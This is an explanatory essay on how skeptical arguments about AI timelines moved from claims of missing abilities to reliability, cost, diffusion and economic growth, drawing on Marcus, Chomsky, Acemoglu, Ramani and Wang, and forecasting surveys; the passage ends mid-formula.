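# How arguments for long AI timelines moved from missing abilities to reliability, adoption and economic impact

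## What separates an AI ability from its economic effect

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some very advanced level or begin to change the world on a large scale. Since about 2020, the debate over them has focused mostly on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. This training enables them to answer questions, summarize documents or write code. An agent is a language model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a company database. Researchers compare these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with an agreed scoring method.

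People who thought very advanced AI was far off often used to point to things that language models could not do. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams lists the familiar arguments that the models are "stochastic parrots", that they cannot do some named thing, or that the technique behind them is about to hit a wall. Williams prefers what he calls responsible skepticism, which means accepting that abilities have grown fast but disputing how quickly and how far they will change the world. Others, many of them economists, had argued this way from the start. The debate is easier to follow if we separate what a system can do from what happens to an economy that has it.

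### Definitions by ability and by effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have tried to make this ability-based definition measurable. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide the mind into ten equally weighted components, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They scored models on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people, with 100 percent as the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score describes human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict automation. Google DeepMind's *Measuring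 Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly lists human cognitive abilities and sets out a method for testing systems against them.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to describe AI's importance without reference to how closely a machine resembled a human mind. Karnofsky gave two definitions. The broad one requires only that AI bring about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The other is more detailed and based partly on ability. For example, a system would qualify if it could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Karnofsky thought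 that anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the broad one, but warned that neither strictly implied the other.

Readers tended to picture too small a change when they saw the term "transformative AI". To correct this, Muehlhauser plotted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The change after the Industrial Revolution is much larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars, and far larger than what people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

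In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have since defined transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their threshold is TFP growth of at least three to five times the historical rate. That rate averaged around 2 percent a year in the United States after the Second World War, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), so transformative AI would mean 6 to 10 percent a year. By comparison, the information technology boom of the late 1990s added 0.6 of a percentage point.

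Transformative AI and AGI could arrive in either order. A system that was superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs might transform the economy without being AGI, and Karnofsky wanted the term "transformative AI" to include that possibility. AGI might also exist for years while the economy grew much as before.

Some definitions of AGI seem to describe an ability but also depend on what society permits. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which sounds like a test that a laboratory could run. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) call that a category error. They point out that whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. If society refuses, the system cannot do the researcher's job, whatever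 its abilities. On this reading, the date of AGI depends on law and custom as well as engineering.

The date given for AGI depends partly on how it is defined. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Benjamin Todd went through the most prominent definitions in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) and concluded that we don't, because the systems of early 2026 were superhuman at some mental tasks but worse than almost everyone at others, such as managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, attributes such disputes to how uneven AI's abilities are. If AI had improved evenly across tasks, every definition of AGI might have come true at about the same time. Because it hasn't, Toner expects big gaps between the dates at which different definitions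 come true.

The wording of a survey question can also change the date that respondents forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, nevertheless describes the later date as one that requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues found the 69-year gap surprising and could not explain it. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction, but much of the difference may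 reflect how the questions were worded.

Long timelines is the view that transformative AI is decades away. The term's usage has also shifted. Toner recalled in *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with long timelines thought there was no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive within, say, the next 30 years. Short timelines meant perhaps 10 or 20 years. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. A prediction of 2040 counted as short timelines in 2020, but someone who made the same prediction today could be considered a skeptic.

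### Four links between ability and output

Before a new AI ability changes an economy, a system must be able to do a task at least once, do it dependably, do it at acceptable cost inside a real organization, and be used by enough organizations to change national output. Skeptics have disputed each of these four steps, and an objection to a later step can be right even if AI has succeeded at all the earlier ones.

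A hypothetical AI agent settles home-insurance claims. After a pipe bursts, a householder sends it photographs of the flooded kitchen and a repair estimate. The agent must read the policy, decide whether it covers the damage, compare the estimate with usual prices, check for signs of fraud, set the payment and send it. The figures below are invented, but the problems are ordinary.

#### Doing the task at least once

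Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under test conditions. An AI agent that handles insurance claims lacks a capability if it never gets a certain kind of claim right, however often the insurer tries. For example, it might be unable to tell from photographs whether a pipe burst suddenly, which the policy covers, or leaked for months, which the policy excludes.

Skeptics argue that language models lack something the task requires, and that more training of the same sort will not supply it. One possibility is continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience on the job. A human insurance adjuster who notices in the first month that a certain contractor pads every estimate will remember it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a system built like o3, then OpenAI's newest model, could not acquire new skills from experience without an explicit update to its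 training, however much engineers refined it. An argument of this type can be refuted by a single counterexample, such as a model correctly settling an insurance claim that it supposedly could not settle.

#### Doing it dependably

Reliability is how consistently, predictably and safely a system does what it is capable of. An unreliable agent might pay a claim for a burst pipe on Monday and reject an identical claim on Tuesday.

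Errors compound over long tasks. Suppose that a settlement takes ten steps, that the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and that it never catches its own mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct settlement is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Raising the success rate of each step to 99 percent raises the overall chance to about 90 percent. Reaching 99 percent overall requires 99.9 percent at each step. Compounding affects an agent less if it can check and repair its own work, which is one reason researchers came to measure reliability separately from capability.

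Some skeptics say that AI errors remain too frequent, or too hard to predict, for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that o3 could handle only tasks where errors have minor consequences, and noted that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, a task people find easy.

#### Doing it at acceptable cost inside an organization

Suppose the agent now settles 99 claims in 100 correctly. A human adjuster costs the insurer $40 per claim, and the agent's computing costs $3. But the insurer can't tell which claims the agent got wrong, and it is liable for the mistakes, so an adjuster reviews every file at $30 each. Connecting the agent to an old claims database and retraining the staff adds $10 per claim. The total is $43 per claim, which is $3 more than the insurer pays without the agent.

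Skeptics claim that the expense and difficulty of fitting AI into existing work will outweigh the savings, at least for a long time. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2025) describes an economic model in which AI suddenly supplies unlimited genius. Much of it goes unused at first because firms have designed most of their workflows so that nobody needs to solve hard, non-routine problems, and managers are slow to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor are likewise very doubtful that agents can serve as "drop-in replacements" for workers without careful testing and integration.

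The same agent, unchanged, could pass this link at a different company. An insurer that let it settle claims under $1,000 without review would pay $13 to process each one, and might tolerate an occasional wrong payment.

#### Reaching enough organizations

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and daily life, including the changes in work that it requires. The insurer in our example saves money with its agent, but the savings stay inside that company because its competitors still keep half their records on paper and some regulators require a person to sign every refusal.

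Even complete adoption in one industry changes national output very little. If handling insurance claims accounted for 0.2 percent of the economy, halving its cost everywhere would free 0.1 percent of output, a one-time gain. A householder whose claim is paid the same afternoon might still wait six weeks for a plumber. Plumbing is then a bottleneck task, one that nobody has automated and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

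Skeptics argue that diffusion takes decades and that the slowest parts of the economy hold back the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products. In their shorter essay, they note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3 percent and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. The economist Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarize, similarly concludes that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited AI intelligence.

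The number of organizations that must adopt AI for it to have an economic effect depends on the task. Millions of firms would have to change before AI office work showed up in national statistics. Only a handful of laboratories would need to adopt recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this process can speed up without limit, but they allow that if it did, some effects might arrive abruptly even while ordinary adoption stayed slow.

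### Three dates

Forecasts of "when AI arrives" may refer to first ability, wide use or a large economic effect. Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. First ability comes when a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it, where outsiders may struggle to confirm it. Wide use comes when the ability is part of common products and workflows. A large economic effect comes when the changes in productivity, jobs or national power are big enough to measure. For the insurance agent, these dates would be the day it first settled a difficult claim correctly, the year most large insurers relied on it, and the year agents like it, across many industries, visibly raised national productivity.

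Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will gain an ability, while economists forecast when it will affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues write that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The length of the gap is disputed. Productivity gains across manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after American factories began to adopt electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Neither precedent settles how long the gap will be, partly because opening an account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

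Some forecasters expect AI abilities to arrive soon and their economic effects to come much later, if at all. Between October 2025 and February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. On average, the economists put the chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent. Even moderate progress meant AI that could complete five-day coding tasks and run research laboratories semi-autonomously. The economists' median forecast for American economic growth in 2050 was nonetheless 2.5 percent a year.

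The economists also gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms every human at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Many would call that AGI. Their median growth forecast for 2050 in this scenario was 3.5 percent. The last full decade in which US growth averaged more than that was 1992 to 2001. Such growth would make the 2050 economy about a quarter larger than in their main forecast, but would still fall well short of the productivity threshold for an industrial revolution given above. The economists were far from certain, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in the rapid scenario.

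## 2020 to 2024: From missing abilities to errors, cost and weak returns

The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey forecast ordinary growth even though they accepted that AI might soon become remarkably capable. The best-known skeptics of the early 2020s instead doubted that AI would become so capable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that language models lacked something that human thought depends on, and that bigger models would lack it too.

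### A missing mechanism

Marcus made the case in early 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million websites, and Marcus treated the model as a test of an old question in philosophy. Empiricists, who follow John Locke, think a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, while nativists, including Chomsky and Marcus, think it must start with some built-in structure, such as ways of representing objects, time and cause. GPT-2 started with almost no such structure, so if it had come to understand language from text alone, that would have been strong evidence for the empiricists.

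GPT-2 wrote fluent, grammatical English and usually kept to its topic. It could finish "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But it could not keep track of simple events. When Marcus described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave the total as five. When he described four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It scored about 20.6 percent on a pilot benchmark Marcus presented in December 2019.

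Marcus concluded that predicting words is only one part of understanding them. Someone who reads the trophy sentence keeps a mental record of what is on the table and updates it when another trophy arrives. He thought GPT-2 had no such record and had learned only which words tend to follow which. Training on more text might improve its predictions, but it would still lack that record.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus magazine, 2022), Marcus identified the missing mechanism as symbol manipulation. A symbol is a code that stands for something, and a program manipulates symbols by applying the same rules whatever they stand for. A program with the rule x = y + 2 can find x for any y, including values it has never processed. Neural networks, the technology behind language models, learn from examples. Marcus argued that they do well on cases that resemble those examples but often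 fail on unfamiliar ones. As evidence he pointed to a 2021 contest to build a program that plays NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so memorizing earlier games helps little. A program based purely on symbols beat the best neural networks by a score of three to one.

GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, still made mistakes about everyday life. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." Many people expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, because researchers at OpenAI had found "scaling laws", which describe how text prediction improves regularly as models and their training data grow. Marcus objected that these laws measured prediction rather than comprehension,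 and that an observed trend can stop. He thought progress was already faltering on tests of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, as he had in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020).

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that language models lack the ability to explain. Their essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in The New York Times that March, used the example of someone holding an apple and then letting go. That person can describe the apple falling or predict beforehand that it will fall. An explanation also gives the cause, gravity, and says that the apple would not have fallen without it. They held that machine learning can only describe and predict, because it estimates which outputs are probable and never proposes a cause.

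Chomsky and colleagues also argued that language models need vast amounts of text, while children learn a language from very little speech. They added that children can acquire only languages with a certain kind of structure, whereas models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as human ones. They called the resulting limits "ineradicable defects". They expected mistakes in grammar, too. A model might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, rather than that there is no point in reasoning with him. They accepted that the programs could help with some narrow tasks, such as computer programming.

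Both essays make much the same argument. Human thought depends on some mechanism, such as rules for manipulating symbols or an ability to reason about causes. Training a model to predict text does not produce this mechanism, however large the model, so the model can't do tasks that need it, except by luck or by drawing on a similar case. AGI would have to do those tasks, so it can't be built until there is a different kind of AI. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

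### What a corrected mistake shows

Later models kept learning to do things that Marcus had shown earlier ones could not do. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a cycle. Someone, usually Marcus, finds that a new model fails at a trivial task and argues that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does the task, and the critics find a slightly harder one. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander points out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists.

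Marcus replied that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new version would avoid the blunders of the one before. He thought that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching AGI.

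A skeptic who counts a model's failures as evidence that it lacks a mechanism must also count its successes as evidence that it has the mechanism. Suppose the skeptic is 80 percent sure that the mechanism is missing, and thinks a model would solve a certain puzzle 20 percent of the time without it and 90 percent of the time with it. The skeptic's confidence that the mechanism is missing should rise to 97 percent if the model fails and fall to 47 percent if it succeeds.

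How much a right answer lowers the skeptic's confidence depends on whether the model could have seen the puzzle before. If the puzzle has been on the internet for a year, a model without the mechanism may well have learned the answer from its training data. Suppose this raises its chance of success from 20 percent to 80. A right answer then lowers the skeptic's confidence only from 80 percent to 78. Marcus therefore had some reason to be unimpressed when a new model solved an old puzzle he had published. Success on problems nobody has seen before is much harder to dismiss.

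In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a December 2024 reply to a technology journalist, Marcus conceded that AI had mastered Winograd schemas faster than he had imagined. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers interpret using everyday knowledge, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."

Inferring long timelines from a missing mechanism also requires assuming that nobody will supply the mechanism soon. Marcus's 2022 essay gave some reason to doubt this. He described two of the most successful AI systems of recent years, AlphaGo and AlphaFold2, as combinations of neural networks and symbols. He also noted that several large technology companies were investing in such combinations, and wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years. Chomsky and colleagues likewise ruled out a breakthrough only if programs like ChatGPT continued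 to dominate the field. Both essays could therefore be right about language models even if AGI were near.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A forecasting tournament held shortly before ChatGPT appeared shows how unlikely fast progress seemed at the time. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks to humanity and the technologies behind them, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy, mostly on short-term questions about geopolitics and economics. The others were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

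The organizers wanted participants to persuade one another as well as to forecast, and they rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and the reasons for them. Teams that expected advanced AI to take a long time raised milder versions of Marcus's objections: scaling laws might fail, AI might need new breakthroughs, models generalize poorly and training data might run out.

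The superforecasters and AI experts predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Contestants write proofs for problems that are new each year, so a model can't succeed by remembering the answers. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the AI experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages).

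| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four outcomes resulted from the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so the mistakes in forecasting them were not independent. Across all 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, which also covered weapons and energy, the superforecasters had nearly the same accuracy as experts answering questions in their own fields. But individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend.

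Nobody can yet score the same forecasters on AI's economic effects, because the relevant questions, such as labor force participation in rich countries and the share of American output that comes from software and information services, won't be resolved until 2030. The closest available evidence concerns climate technology, where forecasters were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000 tons. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. So the people who underestimated what software would be able to do were too optimistic about equipment that someone had to pay for and build. Two questions about climate technology are weak evidence about AI, but the pattern is what someone who expects slow diffusion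 would predict.

A survey after the tournament suggests that the superforecasters already distinguished between AI's abilities and its effect on growth. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. It counted AI as transformative only if it led to a year in which world output was more than 15 percent above that of any earlier year. The superforecasters' median estimates for 2070 were a 13 percent chance of AGI and a 3.8 percent chance of transformative AI. The experts' estimates were higher and closer together, at 25 and 16 percent. Many superforecasters seem to have thought that even a full substitute for human labor might not cause explosive growth. Their estimates were imprecise, though. Elsewhere in the survey, they put the chance of such growth by 2100 at 3 percent, which is lower than their estimate for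 2070.

### An argument with three layers

By 2023 some skeptics were making arguments that did not depend on models failing particular tests, as the economist John Quiggin had done with an economic argument in 2005. The journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang combined many such arguments in a 2023 essay on why transformative AI is hard to achieve. They defined transformative AI by its observed economic impact, because a fixed list of tasks might leave out important work that nobody has thought of. They noted that the trend growth of output per person in the world's leading economy had never exceeded 3 percent a year, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. They did not rule out faster growth from AI, but thought that people should expect it only on strong evidence.

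Their broadest claim is that AI's hardest problems limit its economic effect. In their example, an economy produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, they say, the economy might only double in size. This would happen if, for instance, people always wanted equal numbers of essays and buildings, and each took an hour of work. Without AI, an essay and a building together would take two hours. With AI, they would take 1.01 hours, because the essay would take only 0.01. Once enough writers had moved into construction, the same workforce would produce 1.98 times as much. Even if essays took no time, output could only double.

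Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research. Suppose an invention requires summarizing papers and moving fluids between test tubes. If AI does all the summarizing, people still have to handle the test tubes before anyone can write the next paper. Ramani and Wang quote the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which the teacher lets nobody leave until everyone has finished. They conclude that unless AI transforms every essential part of the economy and every step of innovation, it is more likely to resemble earlier inventions.

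The next layer consists of technical problems that AI had not solved in 2023. Robotics lagged far behind language models, and robots struggled with tasks that require fine motor control, such as tying shoelaces. Models did not reliably learn about cause and effect. Much expert knowledge was also missing from their training data because nobody had written it down. For example, a novice with a detailed recipe still cannot make a great dish, and a master chef may be unable to explain what the recipe leaves out. Ramani and Wang also expected larger models to run into limits on money and data. They cited an estimate that another tenfold increase in computing would require hundreds of billions of dollars in hardware, which the estimate's author considered impractical.

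In the last layer of their argument, Ramani and Wang say that social and economic obstacles may limit AI's effects even if it overcomes these problems. They point out that societies already have the technology to remove many constraints on growth but often fail to use it. How intensively countries used new technologies accounts for a large part of the differences in their incomes during the twentieth century. Historians also attribute Europe's industrial growth partly to luck, such as convenient coal deposits. Ramani and Wang infer that a powerful technology transforms an economy only when many other conditions are right. They thought that some of those conditions, including population growth and international trade, were getting worse.

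Some of the technical arguments have held up better than others. Ramani and Wang thought it significant that OpenAI did not plan to train GPT-5 for some time, but the company released the model two years later. Investors were also willing to spend sums that had seemed impractical. But robots still lag behind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ended in February 2026, a robot that can find its way around a home and do basic tasks was still part of a scenario for 2030.

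These mixed results weaken Ramani and Wang's argument less than they would weaken that of Chomsky and colleagues, which fails if language models can explain things. Ramani and Wang need only one essential obstacle to remain, so they can give up several of their technical claims and keep their conclusion. This also makes their argument difficult to test, because a skeptic can always name another obstacle until growth speeds up. The calculation about essays and buildings is more useful as a test because it assumes that AI can't make construction faster and that people can't find good substitutes for what remains slow, and either assumption could prove false. A robot that lays bricks would undermine the first assumption, and a way to build that required far less labor would have much the same effect.

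### From wrong answers to weak revenue

In August 2023 Marcus published *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* He thought the excitement about AI that produces text, images or other content, and the valuations of the companies selling it, had run far ahead of what it could earn. He argued that the models made too many mistakes, so customers might not pay enough to justify those valuations.

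As he recalls in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), his next article added an argument about competition. AI companies were using similar techniques and training their models on similar data, so OpenAI would not keep its lead and no company would have much protection from its rivals. They would have to cut prices and would struggle to make a profit. This argument would hold even if the models made no mistakes.

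Marcus was warning about errors long before he wrote about revenue. The earliest item in his December 2024 list of past warnings is from 1998, when he wrote that neural networks would have trouble with abstract reasoning and with cases unlike those in their training data. In 2016 he warned that driverless cars would keep meeting situations their makers had not anticipated. In a 2020 essay on GPT-2, he complained that its answers varied wildly from one attempt to the next and advised against trusting such a system with medical questions. Marcus chose the items on the list himself and, except for the Winograd schemas, left out the many flaws that newer models corrected.

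Before 2023, Marcus had also linked errors to wasted investment. In Nautilus he wrote that deep learning was good enough for labeling photographs, where a mistake does little harm, but not for radiology or driving, where one mistake can kill someone. He gave the example of a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, so the driver had to take over. If larger models did not lead to safe driverless cars, he added, investors might have wasted tens of billions of dollars.

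When GPT-2 miscounted trophies in 2020, Marcus took it as a sign that the model had no understanding, but in 2023 he argued that mistakes would keep customers from paying. A model that answers 95 percent of everyday questions correctly undermines the first argument, but the second may still hold because a hospital or an insurer may find one wrong answer in 20 unacceptable.

In his December 2024 reply to the journalist, Marcus wrote that everyone accepted that generative AI could help with programming and brainstorming, and that the question was always whether the benefits outweighed the costs. He listed a lack of profits, growing competition and rising costs among the facts that optimists ignored, and noted that OpenAI did not expect to make a profit before 2029.

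But he did not give up his earlier argument. In *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, published two years after his Nautilus essay, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. In December 2024 he also argued that scaling was producing shrinking gains, and cited comments by the heads of Microsoft and Google that AI would need new breakthroughs. Seven months later, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics. Marcus could still be right that making models larger was bringing diminishing returns, since companies can improve them in other ways, but the result is evidence against the idea that AI's abilities were leveling off.

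### Marcus scores his financial forecast

On November 13, 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus judged that most of his financial predictions had come true, with prices down, competition up and profits still elusive. He cited a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family of models had cost $10 billion to develop, and added that running a model for customers is also expensive. According to Marcus, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had never shown that they could make a profit, except for one quarter at Anthropic that he attributed partly to heavy subsidies from Elon Musk.

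Marcus admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. He thought the bubble might finally be bursting, but added that he could "once again be wrong". By his figures, shares of the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 29 percent in six months, those of the software company Oracle 35 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54 percent. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion in its initial public offering, and Marcus thought it would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion.

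Marcus probably gives himself too much credit here. He gave no date in 2023 for the fall in valuations, so almost any later decline could seem to confirm his warning. In August 2023 he saw the multibillion-dollar valuations of many AI companies as a sign of excess. His pessimistic figure for Anthropic in 2026 was $1.5 trillion, so anyone who had acted on his warning would have missed an enormous rise in prices. He also attributes the recent falls largely to a change of leadership at Nvidia and to what he calls the "Blue Wave", a phrase that usually means Democratic gains in an election. If he is right, the falls are weak evidence that the models make too many mistakes. His predictions about competition and profits hold up better, at least on his own account of the companies' finances.

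AI could have a large effect on the economy even if AI companies make little profit. If rival companies keep cutting their prices, much of the benefit goes to the businesses and people who use AI, and more of those who don't use it have a reason to start. Many investors in Britain's railways lost money in the 1840s, but the country kept the railways. A financial crash could still slow AI down, because the companies rely on outside money to build data centers and train new models. Marcus gives the example of Nscale, a company that rents out computing power for AI, which he thought might fail if Nvidia stopped supporting it.

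## 2024 to 2026: Economists' reasons to expect small or delayed growth

Economists usually estimate how much AI adds to national output by asking how much of a country's work it affects and how much cheaper it makes that work, because AI companies' profits don't measure this. Several economists had expected small or late effects long before ChatGPT, so they didn't adopt these arguments to replace failed claims about missing abilities. But some of their estimates depend on what AI could do when they made them, so better models can make those estimates obsolete.

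### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024 by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in economics. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. Under this theorem, the gain in total factor productivity is the share of output in the affected tasks multiplied by the average cost saving. The earlier insurance example, in which halving the cost of 0.2 percent of the economy freed 0.1 percent of output, used the same reasoning.

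Acemoglu used ratings from earlier research to estimate that language models could help with tasks that make up about 19.9 percent of output. He assumed that only 23 percent of those tasks would be worth automating within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision, which leaves about 4.6 percent of output. He then averaged the results of two studies, one of professional writing and one of customer service, to get a 27 percent saving in labor costs. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

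Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. The two studies covered tasks that are fairly easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expected AI to save less on work that depends on context, such as diagnosing an illness with ambiguous symptoms, so he lowered his estimate to 0.53 percent.

His estimate is small because he multiplied several fractions together. If AI came to affect everything, the affected share of output would rise about 22-fold, from 4.6 to 100 percent. The cost saving could rise less than fourfold, to about 54 percent, even if AI eliminated all labor costs. His estimate therefore depends most on the affected share, which rests on a judgment about which tasks the language models of 2023 could help with.

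The table below starts with Acemoglu's inputs and then relaxes them. The last two rows use round numbers that nobody has measured but that seem reasonable for the much more capable models of 2026.

| Assumption | Output in affected tasks | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Every task on his list is worth automating | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
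| AI can help with half of all work, and half of that is worth automating | 25% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, and AI halves labor costs in those tasks | 25% | 26.8% | 6.7% |

The estimate in the last row is ten times Acemoglu's, but it still adds only about 0.65 of a percentage point a year to growth, about as much as the information technology boom of the late 1990s did. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used the same framework with a wider range of affected occupations and projected a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. Acemoglu's estimate could therefore prove far too low as models improve, while growth still falls well short of an industrial revolution. People who expect growth on that scale have to reject his formula as well as his inputs.

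There are good reasons to doubt the formula, since it is accurate only for small changes and treats AI as a one-time saving on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu set aside AI's effect on research after a single sentence, although this may be the most important way for AI to affect the economy. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields using heavy computing to make discoveries, could double productivity growth. If productivity normally grew by 1 percent a year, doubling that for a decade would add about 10 percent, or roughly 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

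By October 2026, Acemoglu had written that there was "no doubt" about current models' impressive capabilities, in a Twitter exchange that the economist Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. He objected to calling the models superintelligent, because he thinks intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings, and suggested that AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence" instead. This objection is closer to the older debate about what models lack than to his 2024 calculation.

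### Why unlimited progress at one task might only double output

Another economic argument is compatible with AI becoming arbitrarily good at some tasks. The previous section illustrated it with an economy in which people always want equal numbers of essays and buildings. Economists usually make the weaker assumption that people can partly replace one thing with another, and they measure how readily people do so by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of one half, if the price of one task falls 10 percent relative to another, its relative use rises by only about 5 percent.

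Suppose that output depends equally on two tasks, which the economy performs in quantities x and y, and that the elasticity is one half. Then

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y).

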